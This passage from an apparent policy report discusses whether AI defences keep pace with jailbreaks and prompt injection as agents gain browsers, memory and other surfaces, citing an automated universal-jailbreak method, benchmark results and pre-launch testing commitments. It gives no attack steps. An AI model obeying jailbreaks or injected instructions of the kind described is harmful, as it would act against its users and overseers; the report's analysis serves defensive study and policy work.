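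Pessimists add that attackers also improve. Davies reports that his team found more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated method of producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gains on one test may also not hold on another. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. A month later, the same model did badly in Anthropic's own browser test when run without safeguards.

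Much of the disagreement is about two different speeds. Suppose companies open λ new surfaces a year, and each takes an average of T years to repair. In the long run, the number awaiting repair at any time is about

λ × T.

If three new surfaces appeared each year and each took a year to repair, about three would be open at any time. If repairs became twice as fast but new surfaces appeared twice as often, about three would still be open. The optimists' evidence is mostly about the repair time, T, or about how hard it has become to attack a defended surface. The pessimists' strongest point is about λ, the rate at which new surfaces appear, since agents have gained browsers, desktops, memory and teams of other agents in quick succession.

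Nobody has measured either number well. The published evidence indicates that some companies have made attacks much harder on the surfaces and subjects they worked on most, but it doesn't show that the number of weak surfaces is falling. None of the seven surfaces in the table is fully repaired.

### Testing again when a surface opens

Rules could slow the arrival of untested ways to use a model by requiring new tests before each launch, even when the model hasn't changed. Most public commitments are instead tied to the model. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised the US government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. That promise wouldn't cover connecting an old model to a browser unless doing so counted as such an advance.

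OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, comes closer. Under the April 2025 version, a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as enabling fine-tuning, can require a new assessment if the change means the old one no longer applies. OpenAI decides when that happens. The framework deals with severe harms such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so a feature that let strangers read a user's email could fall outside it.

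Companies sometimes test new surfaces even without such a rule. Anthropic measured prompt injection when it piloted Claude for Chrome, so it could add protection while the extension was still in limited use.
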